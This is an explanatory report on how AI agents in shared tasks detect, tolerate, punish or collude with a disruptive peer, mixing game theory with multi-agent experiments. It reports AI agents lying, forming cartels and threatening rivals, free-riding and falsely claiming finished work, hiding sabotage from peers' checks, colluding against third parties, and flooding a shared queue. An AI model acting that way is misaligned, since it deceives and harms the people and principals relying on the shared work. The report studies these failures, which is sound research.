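# How AI agents treat a peer that disrupts shared work

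## What counts as disruption, tolerance, policing and collusion

An AI agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that acts in steps, with tools, memory and some freedom to choose what to do next. In a multi-agent system, several agents act in the same environment and can affect or message one another. Developers use these systems for tasks such as writing software and searching code for security flaws. Any agent in the group may malfunction, shirk, cheat or pursue a different goal, and how the others respond largely determines whether the problem spreads.

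*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as working in a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and plans again. The same design can run as many copies at once. Each copy, or instance, has its own context (roughly, the text it has received and produced so far) and behaves as a distinct entity, so ten instances of one model are ten agents. Each agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation on whose authority it works. A peer is another agent at the same level, neither supervisor nor subordinate. An agent that hands out subtasks is therefore not a peer of the workers that carry them out, though the workers are peers of one another.

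Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that hardly any connect their agents on purpose. More often, agents that serve different people end up working in the same document, calendar or codebase. Researchers have built closer arrangements. In the AI Village, which Kozobarich describes in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, agents have a common goal and their own virtual computers, and they communicate through group chat, email and Google Docs. The experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) include agents that share a forum and a code repository, agents that queue jobs for a system with limited capacity, and agents that compete to sell through a public board of listings. Agents can affect each other through a queue or a price list even if they never exchange messages.

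Damage can spread through any such link. An agent may accept a peer's wrong output, build on it and pass the result along, often with wider consequences at each step. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a shared order record holds the entries "coffee", "18" and "03-07-2026". The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent prepares 18 crates for 3 July. Harm also spreads through shared resources. If a team has one daily pool of credits for an outside service and some agents draw on it freely, the credits run out and every task stalls, even those of agents that used few. Testing each agent beforehand does not rule this out. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that safety often fails to carry over from members to groups, because a group can lack a good property that every member has and can have a dangerous capability that no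 member has.

### Causes of disruption

A disruptor is the one agent whose conduct damages or blocks the others' work. The definition leaves out motive because peers see the conduct first and learn its cause later, if at all. The cause still strongly affects which response is reasonable.

The simplest cause of disruption is malfunction, as when an agent misreads a unit, invents a figure or loses track of a long task. A free-rider could do its share but leaves it to others. Economists study this temptation in the public goods game, where each player gains by contributing nothing, though the group does best if everyone contributes. A cheat breaks a rule to look successful, for instance by claiming to have finished a job it did not. Anderson expects some kinds of training to encourage both free-riding and cheating. If developers reward each agent for its apparent contribution to a group, an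 agent can gain by doing less, claiming more and obscuring its work so that others cannot take the credit. A saboteur damages the work deliberately. An agent can become a saboteur by reading text in which an outsider has planted instructions, and these instructions can spread from one agent to the next.

When agents have conflicting instructions, disruption need not be anyone's fault. Two agents with different users may each do exactly as told and still look like a vandal to the other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls a failure to cooperate "conflict" when the agents have different goals and "miscoordination" when they have the same goal. Finally, an honest agent may refuse to take part in something wrong that the group is doing. It still counts as a disruptor under the definition, because it blocks what the others are doing.

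A bug, an attack and a user's request can look identical from outside, since any of them could make a file vanish. Reid and colleagues caution that a word like "colluding" describes a pattern of behaviour and its effects, and implies nothing about understanding or intent. This report uses "cheat" and "saboteur" in the same way.

### What the other agents can do

| Response | What the others do |
|---|---|
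| Not noticing | Go on relying on the disruptor, with no sign in their messages, reasoning or actions that they have registered a problem |
| Tolerating | Register the problem and carry on without acting against the disruptor |
| Joining in | Copy the disruptor's conduct after seeing it |
| Shielding | Act to spare the disruptor a consequence that people have ordered or would order |
| Reporting | Tell other agents or people about the conduct; this is whistleblowing when it exposes wrongdoing |
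| Warning | Report to those whom the conduct could harm, so that they can protect themselves |
| Sanctioning | Impose a cost on the disruptor because of what it did |
| Excluding | Cut the disruptor off from the shared work, wholly or in part |
| Making terms | Agree with the disruptor on how each will act from then on |

An agent that doesn't notice a disruption and one that tolerates it can produce the same finished work, so an observer needs the agents' messages or recorded reasoning to tell the two cases apart. An agent that discards a peer's bad figures without telling anyone protects its own work but leaves everyone else's exposed, which counts as tolerating. It may also be second-order free-riding, which means leaving the work of punishing a free-rider to others.

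*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) distinguishes soft exclusion, in which an agent keeps working but with fewer partners and under closer scrutiny, from temporary removal and permanent debarment. Excluding a colleague is a sanction if the agent does it because of what the colleague did, and a use of force if the agent does it merely to clear the way for its own task.

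### Whose rules, and who pays

Agents coordinate whenever they adjust their actions to one another, and most coordination is harmless or useful. Collusion is coordination that serves the agents or their goals at the expense of a third party or the rules they were given. Policing means detecting, reporting or penalizing conduct that breaks the rules of the shared work.

Policing and collusion can consist of the same acts. Idowu and colleagues point out that stable collusion needs strong internal monitoring and a credible threat of punishment. A cartel, a group of sellers who have agreed to keep prices high, has to watch its members and punish any that undercut the agreed price. Open ascending auctions suit cartels for this reason, since bidders can see a deviation and punish it at once, while in a sealed-bid auction a member can defect and win the contract before the others find out. To the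 cartel, a seller who returns to honest pricing is the disruptor. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) makes the more general point that successful cooperation often depends on coercion and can harm those it leaves out.

So the same acts can be policing or collusion, depending on whose rules the group enforces and whom it harms. A group is policing if it enforces rules that principals, a platform or the law gave to the agents, and the harm falls on the agent that broke them. It is colluding if it enforces a rule that the agents made among themselves and that conflicts with the given rules, or if it serves its own goals in a way that harms somebody outside the arrangement, such as a customer or another agent's user.

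Why ask both? Because a definition built on only one of them goes wrong. A common account of collusion has three parts: a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and mutual benefit at the expense of others. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) keeps secrecy in its definition. Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, drop secrecy and intention and build on the benefit. Take two joint policies, π and π′, where a joint policy fixes how every agent acts. Then π′ is weakly collusive relative to π if each of at least two colluders has a higher utility under π′ and each victim has a lower one. (It is strongly collusive if, in addition, no agent could gain under either policy by changing its own conduct alone.)

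The weak test surely gives the wrong result when agents police a free-rider. Let π be the state in which one agent idles while the rest work, and π′ the state in which the rest jointly compel it to do its share. Every enforcer is better off in π′ and the idler is worse off, so the enforcers qualify as colluders under the test. Measuring gains and losses more precisely will not fix this, because the test leaves out what the idler owed under the rules.

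Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, also reject the utility test, but on the grounds that it is unclear whether language models have coherent utilities. Their own test requires that the members of a group communicated, if only through intermediaries or by observing one another's past actions, and then took an action that the platform's operator counts as harmful. They would prefer to require that the communication caused the action, but checking this means rerunning events without the communication, which is often impossible.

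Under this test, agents that discipline an idler are rightly not counted as colluding. Read strictly, though, the test depends entirely on what the operator counts as harmful, and an operator's satisfaction is poor evidence that no one has colluded. If the operator wants bad work approved, agents that approve it and push out the one objector pass the test, even if the public is harmed. Pricing agents raise a similar problem, since the company that deploys them typically gains from their collusion, as Reid and colleagues observe, and its customers bear the cost.

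### Four invented cases

Six agents plan a water company's pumping from a shared table of meter readings, and one of them enters gallons in a column for litres. If the others block it from writing to the table and tell the company, they are policing, because they enforce the company's rule and only the faulty agent loses anything, namely its access. If they instead replace its figures with plausible guesses and agree to say nothing so they can meet the deadline, they are colluding. They have still acted together against the faulty agent's work, but the company now plans with invented numbers.

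In the second case, five agents are translating a manual, forty pages each. One marks its pages "in progress" and waits for the others to do them. The project's rules allow the team to cut an idle member's computing budget, and the other four do so. They are policing a free-rider. If the four had instead agreed among themselves to work slowly so that the job would last, and had cut the fifth agent's budget because it worked at full speed, they would have been enforcing a collusive slowdown that the client pays for.

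In the third case, three agents share a codebase. Two work for a user who wants dates in American order. The third works for a user who asked for international order, so it keeps overwriting the other agents' code. It has broken no shared rule. If the two lock it out, they harm its user, who has done nothing wrong. By the definitions this is collusion, though perhaps unwitting, since the two may not know that the other user exists. If the owner of the codebase had required a review before anyone overwrites a file, blocking unreviewed changes would be policing, because it would enforce a rule. That rule still would not settle which date format to use. The agents would do better to negotiate or ask the owner.

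In the last example, five agents check safety reports on lifts. Four agree to approve the final sixty without reading them. The fifth refuses to sign, and the batch needs its signature, so the four remove its reviewing rights. This closely resembles what the translators did to the idler, but the four are enforcing their own rule, and people who ride in the lifts bear the risk. If the fifth agent tells the inspectorate, it is whistleblowing. If the inspectorate had told the agents to read only a sample, the fifth would be obstructing legitimate work, even if it was sincere, and giving its share to another agent would enforce the inspectorate's rule.

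### What "would they?" can mean

Someone who asks whether agents would turn on a disruptor may be asking about incentives, observed behaviour or a stable disposition. Incentives concern whether turning on the disruptor would benefit the agents. Observed behaviour is what particular models did in a particular test. A stable disposition is a tendency that appears without prompting and persists when the wording, tools and stakes change.

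We can infer an agent's behaviour from its incentives only if it pursues its payoff consistently, and Rose and colleagues doubt that AI agents do. Training can also change an agent's behaviour while the game stays the same. Anderson recounts that Claude models lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest between vending businesses, and that this conduct disappeared once Anthropic removed certain training, including training meant to make the models resistant to adversarial agents.

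Behaviour observed in only one set-up is weak evidence of a disposition, because language models respond to small changes in the wording of a prompt and may not repeat a success from one trial to the next. A model's knowledge is even weaker evidence. All the models in Anthropic's experiments could recognise in the abstract that sources of information have their own incentives, but they were not disposed to act on this unprompted. A group of agents can also be unsafe without having a stable disposition. According to Anderson, agents with no lasting goal of their own can still pursue a bad goal hard in a single setting, and when one instance does so, others are likely to follow.

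## What agents stand to gain or lose by acting against a disruptor

When a game's payoffs are clear, as they are in the public goods game, one can calculate an agent's incentives before running any agents. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put students into groups of four and gave each of them 20 tokens a round. A player could keep the tokens or put any number of them into a shared project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including those who had contributed nothing. A player who contributes g tokens when the group contributes G in total therefore earns 20 − g + 0.4G.

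A player gets back only 0.4 tokens for each token it contributes, so a player who cares only about its own earnings contributes nothing, whatever the others do. But the group as a whole gets back 1.6 tokens for each token contributed. The earnings below assume that each player contributes either everything or nothing.

| Players who contribute all 20 tokens | Each contributor earns | Each non-contributor earns |
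|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

When one of four contributors starts free-riding, it gains 12 tokens (44 instead of 32) and the other three lose 8 each.

### Refusing to go on contributing

The simplest reply to a free-rider is to stop contributing too. Suppose that four agents play round after round. Each contributes everything until somebody fails to, and from then on contributes nothing. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that an agent gives to the next round relative to the present one. (If the work may stop after any round, δ can stand for the chance that it goes on.) An agent that always contributes earns 32 a round, which is worth 32/(1 − δ) in all. An agent that defects earns 44 once and 20 in every later round, which is worth 44 + 20δ/(1 − δ). Contributing is at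 least as good when

32 ≥ 44(1 − δ) + 20δ, that is, when δ ≥ (44 − 32)/(44 − 20) = 0.5.

Permanent retaliation deters any agent that values the next round at least half as much as the current one. It deters no one in a single-round job, or in the last round of a longer job if the agents know it is the last. Since they can foresee that everyone will defect in that round, they have no future cooperation to protect by contributing in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

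Carrying out the threat also lowers the agents' own earnings. Three agents that tolerate a permanent free-rider still earn 24 tokens a round each, but they earn only 20 if they retaliate. Each would give up 4 tokens a round, indefinitely, to reduce the free-rider's earnings by 24.

Three agents can sensibly keep contributing alongside a free-rider indefinitely if they are patient enough. The folk theorems, a family of results in game theory, show that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pattern of average payoffs that gives each player at least what it can secure by itself. In this game that is 20 tokens, and the three contributors earn 24 each. Suppose they ignore the free-rider and threaten to stop contributing only if one of the three stops. An agent that stopped would earn 36 once and 20 thereafter, so it does at least as well by continuing if δ is at least (36 − 24)/(36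 − 20) = 0.75. Such a group enforces contributions from everyone except the disruptor. Repeated play therefore makes both policing and tolerance possible, and the theory does not predict which will occur.

### Paying to punish

A group can do much better if its members can single out the free-rider for punishment. Fehr and Gächter added a second stage to each round of their game. Players saw what each of the others had contributed and could pay to reduce anyone's earnings. Each punishment point took away 10 per cent of what the target had earned in the round. One point cost 1 token and ten points cost 30.

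Selfish players should ignore the option to punish. In the last round, punishing lowers a player's own payoff and brings nothing in return, so nobody punishes and the option does not change contributions. The same reasoning again applies to each earlier round, back to the first. The two economists designed the experiment to make this prediction as clear as possible. Everyone knew there would be ten rounds. Players were anonymous, and the software shuffled the order in which it listed their contributions, so nobody could build a reputation even in a group that stayed together.

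The 112 students' behaviour contradicted the prediction. In groups that stayed together, they contributed 7.5 tokens on average without the punishment option and 17.0 with it. The gap was wider in the final round, at 3.2 against 18.2. In groups that changed every round, where a punisher could hardly expect to benefit later, the averages were 3.7 without the option and 11.5 with it. Students punished a player more heavily the further that player's contribution fell below the others' average. In the lasting groups, 89 per cent of those punished for contributing less than the full amount gave more in the next round.

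For a worked example a flat price is easier. In an experiment that the same researchers published in 2002, and that Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation* summarizes, a player could give up one unit of money to take three from somebody else. At that price it takes 4 tokens to cancel the free-rider's gain of 12. Three punishers who share the bill pay 4/3 tokens each, and a lone punisher pays all 4. (The rising prices of the 2000 experiment lead to much the same place. Three points cut the free-rider's 44 tokens to 30.8, just below what it would have earned by contributing. Three punishers can buy them for 1 token each, but one punisher has to pay 4.)

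Punishing a free-rider does not recover the 8 tokens that each contributor has already lost, so the punisher gains only if the free-rider contributes in the next round. If that happens, even an agent that punishes alone gets 8 more tokens in that round for the 4 it spent, which is worthwhile if it values the next round at least half as much as the current one. Punishing this way sacrifices far less than grim trigger, which stops all the work to punish one agent.

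### Why each would rather leave it to the others

The case for punishment is strongest when the next round counts in full, any one agent can stop the free-riding by spending 4 tokens, and the free-riding continues if no one does. An agent that punishes then gains 8 − 4 = 4 tokens. It gains 8 if a peer punishes instead, and nothing if no one does. All three potential punishers do better if the free-rider is punished, but each does best if another agent does it. This is second-order free-riding, in the form game theorists call a volunteer's dilemma.

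Suppose the three agents cannot talk and each decides independently, with the same probability q of holding back. In equilibrium, an agent must be indifferent between acting, which gains it 4 for certain, and holding back, which gains it 8 unless both others also hold back. So 4 = 8(1 − q²), which makes q about 0.71. The probability that all three hold back is then q³, or about 35 per cent. This probability rises with the number of potential punishers, reaching about 46 per cent for ten with the same payoffs, even though any one of them would profit from acting alone.

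Splitting the cost helps only if the agents can rely on one another to pay. If one of the three doesn't pay its 4/3 tokens and the other two make up the difference, it saves its share, so each agent has a reason to hold back. If the other two pay only their own shares, the free-rider loses just 8 tokens and ends the round with 36, which is still more than it would have earned by cooperating.

An obvious remedy is to punish those who fail to punish. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, proposed this in 1986 as a "metanorm", a norm that other norms must be enforced, and tested it in a computer simulation of evolving strategies. *The evolution of metanorms* replicated his work and generally supported his results, but not his speculation that the sanctions against defectors and those against non-punishers have to be linked. Agents must still spend tokens to punish the non-punishers, but fewer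 than the original punishment required. If an agent saves 4/3 tokens by not punishing, its peers can cancel that gain by spending 4/9 of a token on punishing it, so they have less to gain by holding back themselves.

People seem to hold something like this norm. Mathew (2017), in *How the Second-Order Free Rider Problem Is Solved in a Small-Scale Society*, presented invented cases to the Turkana of Kenya, who rely on informal sanctions to get men to take part in warfare. Her subjects said they wanted to punish people who leave sanctioning to others and people who sanction irresponsibly. Their responses to invented cases are weaker evidence than what they would do if punishing required a personal sacrifice.

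Metanorms cannot explain why the students in Zurich punished, however, because the students never learned who had punished whom and so could not single out a peer for failing to punish. Fehr and Gächter conjecture that people dislike being the "sucker" who contributes while others do not, and will pay to act on that dislike. If they are right, human groups overcome second-order free-riding partly because many of their members do not calculate as the theory assumes, and an artificial agent that did would be worse at policing its peers than the students were.

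### The argument that capable agents would police a disruptor

Put together, these pieces yield an argument that capable agents sharing a task would turn on a member that damages it:

1. They notice the disruptor.
2. They care about the shared result.
3. Acting against the disruptor costs less than it saves.
4. One of them moves first.
5. Therefore, they police the disruptor.

Each of the four premises is plausible by itself, but the conclusion follows only if all four hold in the same group at the same time, which is less likely.

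Agents can easily notice a disruptor in the laboratory because the software displays every contribution. A team that sees only the finished product has more trouble identifying the disruptor. If the four players could see only the total, each contributor would know that 20 of the 60 tokens it expected from its peers were missing, but not who had kept them. If it picked a target at random, it would choose an innocent peer two times out of three. More capable agents may not do better, since a more capable disruptor can also hide its conduct better.

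It is doubtful that even human punishers act out of concern for the shared result. *'Altruistic' and 'antisocial' punishers are one and the same* found no correlation between how much people contributed to the public good and how much they punished. According to *Do humans really punish altruistically* (2013), many experiments let people punish somebody who has harmed them personally, so the motive may be revenge, and people invest conspicuously little in punishment in similar experiments that rule revenge out. Agents might police a disruptor from some other motive, but then there is no longer a reason to expect capable agents in particular to do it. An agent that cares about finishing its own part may find it best to work around the disruptor and say nothing. An agent that does care about the shared result has the same motive to act against an honest member who stops the group from doing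 something wrong.

The premise about costs holds in the worked example, where 4 tokens buy 8, but it often fails in practice because some punishment is misdirected. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2004), in *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning*, reviewed several experiments in which players also punished high contributors. They concluded that sanctions by individual players raise contributions but usually bring little or no net gain, since they are costly and sometimes hit the wrong person. Fehr and Gächter report somewhat better results. Their lasting groups earned less with the punishment option than without it for the first three rounds and more from the fourth, with a lead of about 20 per cent in the last round. In groups that changed every round, the gain appeared only in the final two rounds. A short task may therefore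 end before the gains from punishment exceed its costs.

Software agents have an advantage here because reporting a disruptor to a project's owner may take only a few words, while a student had to give up money to act against one. If reporting takes that little effort and the owner acts on the report, even a small saving can make it worthwhile. But a false report mostly harms the accused agent and its user, which makes reports easier to send, including false ones.

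Some agent still has to act first. This is also easier when acting requires little of the agent, but the incentive to wait remains, and an agent that can predict its peers well will also see when it can leave the job to them. If agents can talk, each can announce that it will do its share if enough of the others do, and wait for their answers before acting. A project's owner can also give the job to one named agent, which then has nobody to leave it to.

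Of the four premises, capability most directly affects noticing, and it may reduce what an agent loses by acting. It doesn't make an agent care about the shared result, and it could make an agent less likely to act first. The argument is therefore strongest for a long task in which everyone's contributions are visible, reporting takes little effort and one agent has the duty to report. In that setting, this arrangement accounts for most of the policing, and an agent of modest ability might do it just as well.

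### Where a language model's payoffs come from

The students received Swiss francs for their tokens, but a language model has no use for tokens. A payoff affects its choices only to the extent that its prompt tells it to pursue the payoff or its training has disposed it to. The weight δ that a model gives the next round is just as uncertain, because nobody can read it directly from the model.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that the prompt can largely determine how agents play. They had agents built on Google's Gemini Pro play two games, one in which agents bid for shares of a fixed resource and one in which firms choose how much to produce. In both, selfish play leaves everyone worse off than restraint would. Agents told to maximize only their current-round profit settled into selfish play. Agents told to maximize their total over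 many rounds recognized that the game was repeated, but changed their moves only slowly and cautiously. When the prompt gave no time horizon, the agents wavered between short-term and long-term play, and the result depended heavily on the model.

A fourth kind of prompt explained that everyone would gain if they all lowered their bids, and told the agents to match a low bid and punish exploitation by bidding high in the next round. With this prompt, the agents reached nearly the best joint outcome. Yao and colleagues then derived equations from the agents' written reasoning and fitted them to their moves. The weight an agent gave to the others' payoffs shrank in proportion to the rounds remaining, and fell almost to zero as soon as an opponent broke from the cooperative pattern. In the last round, the agents stopped penalizing deviations, reasoning that a penalty could no longer change anything.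 With several agents, cooperation also depended on each agent seeing what every other agent did. When they saw only totals, they did not get near the best outcome.

This is close to the textbook account, in which cooperation fades as a known end approaches and a deviation brings a quick response. But the agents' instructions included the textbook's advice, so their retaliation is weak evidence of what they would do unprompted. They also did not always retaliate. In one round an agent had bid 0.1 while its opponent bid 0.2 and took the larger share. The agent calculated that it was earning 0.566, more than the 0.50 it had earned before either of them lowered its bid, so it tolerated the partial free-rider and kept its bid low to invite the opponent to follow. Other experiments directly test whether language models will give up their own points to punish a free-rider.

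Grim trigger also requires agents to remember the offence. An agent whose context is wiped between tasks cannot punish a peer for an earlier defection unless it has left itself a note, and it cannot recognize the peer if the operator has replaced it with a fresh instance. The fresh instance has also learned nothing from its predecessor's punishment. Anthropic makes a similar point about trust, noting that people keep one another honest through reputations, courts and colleagues with long memories, and that agents so far have none of these. In the worked example, an agent that expects to meet its peers only once has a δ of zero, so threats about later rounds cannot deter it.

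### When the peers are copies of one model

Agents that run on the same model often do not choose independently, although the calculation of who volunteers assumed that they do. Anthropic observes that agents differ only in their model, their context and the software around them, and that when all three are alike, agents do much the same thing even with an enormous range of options. In one experiment, 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch of the code named "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler able to compile itself. The agents could have talked to each other and divided up the possible projects. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

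In theory, similarity could make agents cooperate. Suppose each peer makes the same choice as the agent with probability p. If the agent contributes, it can expect 0.4 × (20 + 60p) = 8 + 24p tokens. If it keeps its tokens, it can expect 20 + 0.4 × 60(1 − p) = 44 − 24p. Contributing is better once p exceeds 0.75. Perfect copies always make the same choice, so each gets 32 tokens if they contribute and 20 if they don't. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent ought to reason this way, because its choice is evidence of what its copies will do but does not cause them to do it.

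The agents in Anthropic's experiments were alike but did not get this benefit. They played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect and faces the same temptation as in the public goods game. They could communicate, and they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their total rewards. Anthropic gives no scores for this game, so the size of the loss is unclear.

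With no other means of coordinating, agents in the job queue experiment soon set up background programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests. Asking more often makes sense for an agent if no others do it, but when all of them do, the queue is useless to everyone. Such a group has no disruptor to police because all its members behave alike, and it has no contributor left to object.

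A group of copies can still contain a single disruptor, for instance if an outsider's planted instructions have reached only one of them. The other three then tend to respond the same way. They may all wait for somebody else to act, so nobody does. Or each may decide it must act alone and spend the full 4 tokens. Together they would spend 12 and take 36 from the free-rider, leaving it with 8 of its 44 tokens when a loss of 12 would have been enough. Identical agents may never fall between these extremes, as independent agents sometimes would.

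Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than this, because they will have different histories and will not all run on its Claude models, but it still expects them to behave more alike than people would. It suggests a central forum where agents can agree on protocols, and says the forum's success would depend on the agents' prompts and motivations and on how inclined the model is to collaborate. For the volunteer's dilemma, the protocol could simply assign each agent a number and make the lowest-numbered witness responsible for acting. Even exact copies could divide the work this way, because they need only one difference in their contexts, such as the assigned number.

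## Whether agents notice a peer that misleads or sabotages them

The argument that capable agents would police a disruptive peer depends on them noticing the disruption. If an agent misses the problem, we can't infer from its silence what it would do if it knew.

Agents that do nothing about a disruptive peer may have seen no evidence of the disruption. They may have seen the evidence but not put it together, for instance because they never compared two contradictory reports. Or they may have understood what the peer was doing and tolerated it. The remedy depends on the cause, since more evidence will not change the behavior of an agent that already knows about the disruption.

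### A listener with one lying source

In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of whether Claude models connect evidence they already have. A listener agent made 10 to 15 scored decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not observe. It relied on four scripted scouts. Each reported part of the truth, but one also lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered. Nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

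Anthropic compared the listener with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports. "Learn who lies" drops a scout once two others have contradicted it. Suppose traffic on the southern route moves at 35 km/h. Two honest scouts report 30 km/h for the northern route, and the liar reports 60. The average for the northern route is 40, so "trust everyone" picks it even though it is slower. Once the liar is dropped, the average is 30, and "learn who lies" correctly picks the southern route.

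As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent. Newer models generally came closer to a policy with information from the start about who is lying.

The scores measure decisions, so they don't show why the weaker models erred. A listener that suspected the liar but still included the liar's reports in its average would score the same as one that never compared the reports. The listener also had nobody to warn and could only protect its own choices.

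### A lone peer who is right

Anthropic also ran a test in which agents could fail by trusting a peer too little. It used the "hidden profile" design from social psychology. Four agents discuss two options, such as two job candidates, and then vote. The facts that all four know favour the worse option, but facts known only to individual agents show that the other is better.

Across 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option by majority in about 85 per cent of them. Groups of the other models did so in 17 to 36 per cent, although a single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. If four agents each tossed a coin, a majority would choose the better option in about 31 per cent of episodes, so the best of the other models barely beat chance.

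An agent with a decisive fact can look like a disruptor in a group, because it delays a decision that everyone else is ready to make. The others may hear the fact and still vote with the consensus, or the agent may never mention it. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) investigated which happens in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time, against 80.7 per cent for single agents with all the facts. The researchers then made every agent disclose everything it knew in the first round. On a set of 18 tasks, this raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent.

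So these agents could use a fact once they had it, and they failed mostly because the agent that held it kept quiet. Some of the low scores in Anthropic's test probably have the same cause, which would mean the group lacked information rather than distrusted a peer. But the agents were forced to disclose their facts before any consensus could form, so the result doesn't show that a group would listen to a peer that spoke up late.

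### Why a general dose of suspicion cannot fix both

An agent that discounts any source that disagrees with the rest will do better against the lying scout but worse in a hidden-profile group. Anthropic concludes that raising or lowering suspicion overall would fix one failure and worsen the other. However, Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so the two skills can improve together. Agents need to tell a liar from an honest dissenter, and the tests suggest a way to do it. The lying scout contradicts things that others have seen, while the peer with the decisive fact adds something the others had no chance to see.

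*Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) measured how much general suspicion harms shared work. Four agents running on GPT-5.4 mini prepared soup in a cooking game, chatting while they worked. In three-quarters of the 720 episodes, one agent had secret instructions to misbehave about 30 per cent of the time. A mild prompt instructed the others to point out bottlenecks and question the relevant agent. A strong prompt also instructed them to identify who was causing a breakdown and confront that agent.

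| What the fourth player did | Soups with the mild prompt | Soups with the strong prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Promised one thing and did another | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Took over other players' jobs | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Left ingredients in inconvenient places | 2.7 | 4.8 |

When no one was at fault, agents with the strong prompt mistook ordinary delays for failures and kept interrupting each other. The strong prompt raised output by 2.1 soups in teams with the most damaging player and lowered it by 3.0 in healthy teams. It therefore raises average output only if more than about 59 per cent of teams contain such a player, and a developer who expected that many would do better to fix the agents than to rely on the prompt.

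Hu (2026) identifies a more general obstacle in *One Axis, No Brake*, which had small open models answer multiple-choice questions, see their peers' answers, and answer again. Changing an answer does harm exactly when the first answer was right, so a model can screen out harmful changes only as well as it can tell whether its first answer was right. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best signals of this scored between 0.64 and 0.89. Hu also adjusted the models' internal activity to make them trust their own answers more or less, and harmful and helpful changes rose and fell together. The peers gave votes without reasons, so the limit applies most clearly to an agent with no other information. The listener in Anthropic's test had more, because it could check the scouts against one another.

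Compromising between peers has the same defect as applying a fixed level of suspicion. According to *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams of language models tend to compromise, which protects them from hostile input. But it also made them underperform by 6.3 to 41.1 per cent, even when they knew which member was the expert.

Agents can also suspect the wrong peer. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes an informal contest in the AI Village in which 12 agents built a game together, knowing that any of them might be a saboteur trying to slip in references to eggs. They caught four saboteurs but missed two, including Opus 4.6, which had drawn its egg as a shape that the others' text scanners could not detect. DeepSeek-V3.2 grew suspicious of GPT-5, which had been rather quiet because of technical problems, and claimed to find the letters "EGG" in the blank spaces of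 its code. The others voted unanimously to exclude GPT-5, which had never been a saboteur. The rules had primed the agents to expect sabotage, so the contest is weak evidence of how often agents make false accusations in ordinary work.

### Evidence that agents hold but do not use

The same agent may catch an error in one setting and overlook it in another. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave models a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed about a number. One source backed its estimate with an impossible statistic, such as a margin of error about fifty times too narrow for the sample. When Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed that claim in isolation, it caught the flaw every time. In the thread, it questioned the figure in its written reasoning in only 15.4 per cent of cases, and it still endorsed the source in 65 per cent of those.

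Out of 100 such cases, then, Opus 4.5 left the figure unquestioned in about 85, questioned it but still relied on the source in 10, and questioned it without endorsing the source in 5. The first group had the evidence and the skill but did not put them together, and the second comes close to tolerating. (Written reasoning is an imperfect record of what a model has registered, so the boundary between the two is uncertain.)

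Pradhan and Goley report that prompts to check the numbers produced blanket scepticism, because every model that came to trust false statistics less also trusted valid ones less. That conclusion seems too harsh for Opus 4.5. On a scale from 0 (following the others) to 1 (adopting the source's estimate), the prompt to check for consistency cut the weight it gave impossible statistics from 0.67 to 0.43, but the weight it gave valid ones only from 0.68 to 0.63. The other five models were worse at telling the two apart.

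Agreement among peers can also stop an agent from acting on what it knows. In some of the 22,500 trials in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), models worked out the right answer but gave a wrong one to match the majority. Being told that the peers agreed was enough to cause this, even if the models never talked to them.

In the kitchen game, the agents usually identified the player that was misbehaving but less often worked out what it was doing. For each kind of misconduct, a teammate directed a correction at the right player in at least 88 per cent of episodes, with the highest rate, 97 per cent, for the player that misplaced ingredients. But a message both addressed that player and described what was wrong in only 31 per cent of those episodes, compared with 61 per cent for the player that broke its promises. Teammates kept asking for the missing tomato slices without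 realizing that the player had left them on an out-of-the-way table.

Teams recovered best from broken promises, often because a teammate did the promised work instead. Heo and colleagues credit messages that name the agent at fault and explain what went wrong. They may be right, but an obvious fault would lead to both clearer messages and faster recovery, even if the messages had no effect.

### Six coding agents and a traitor

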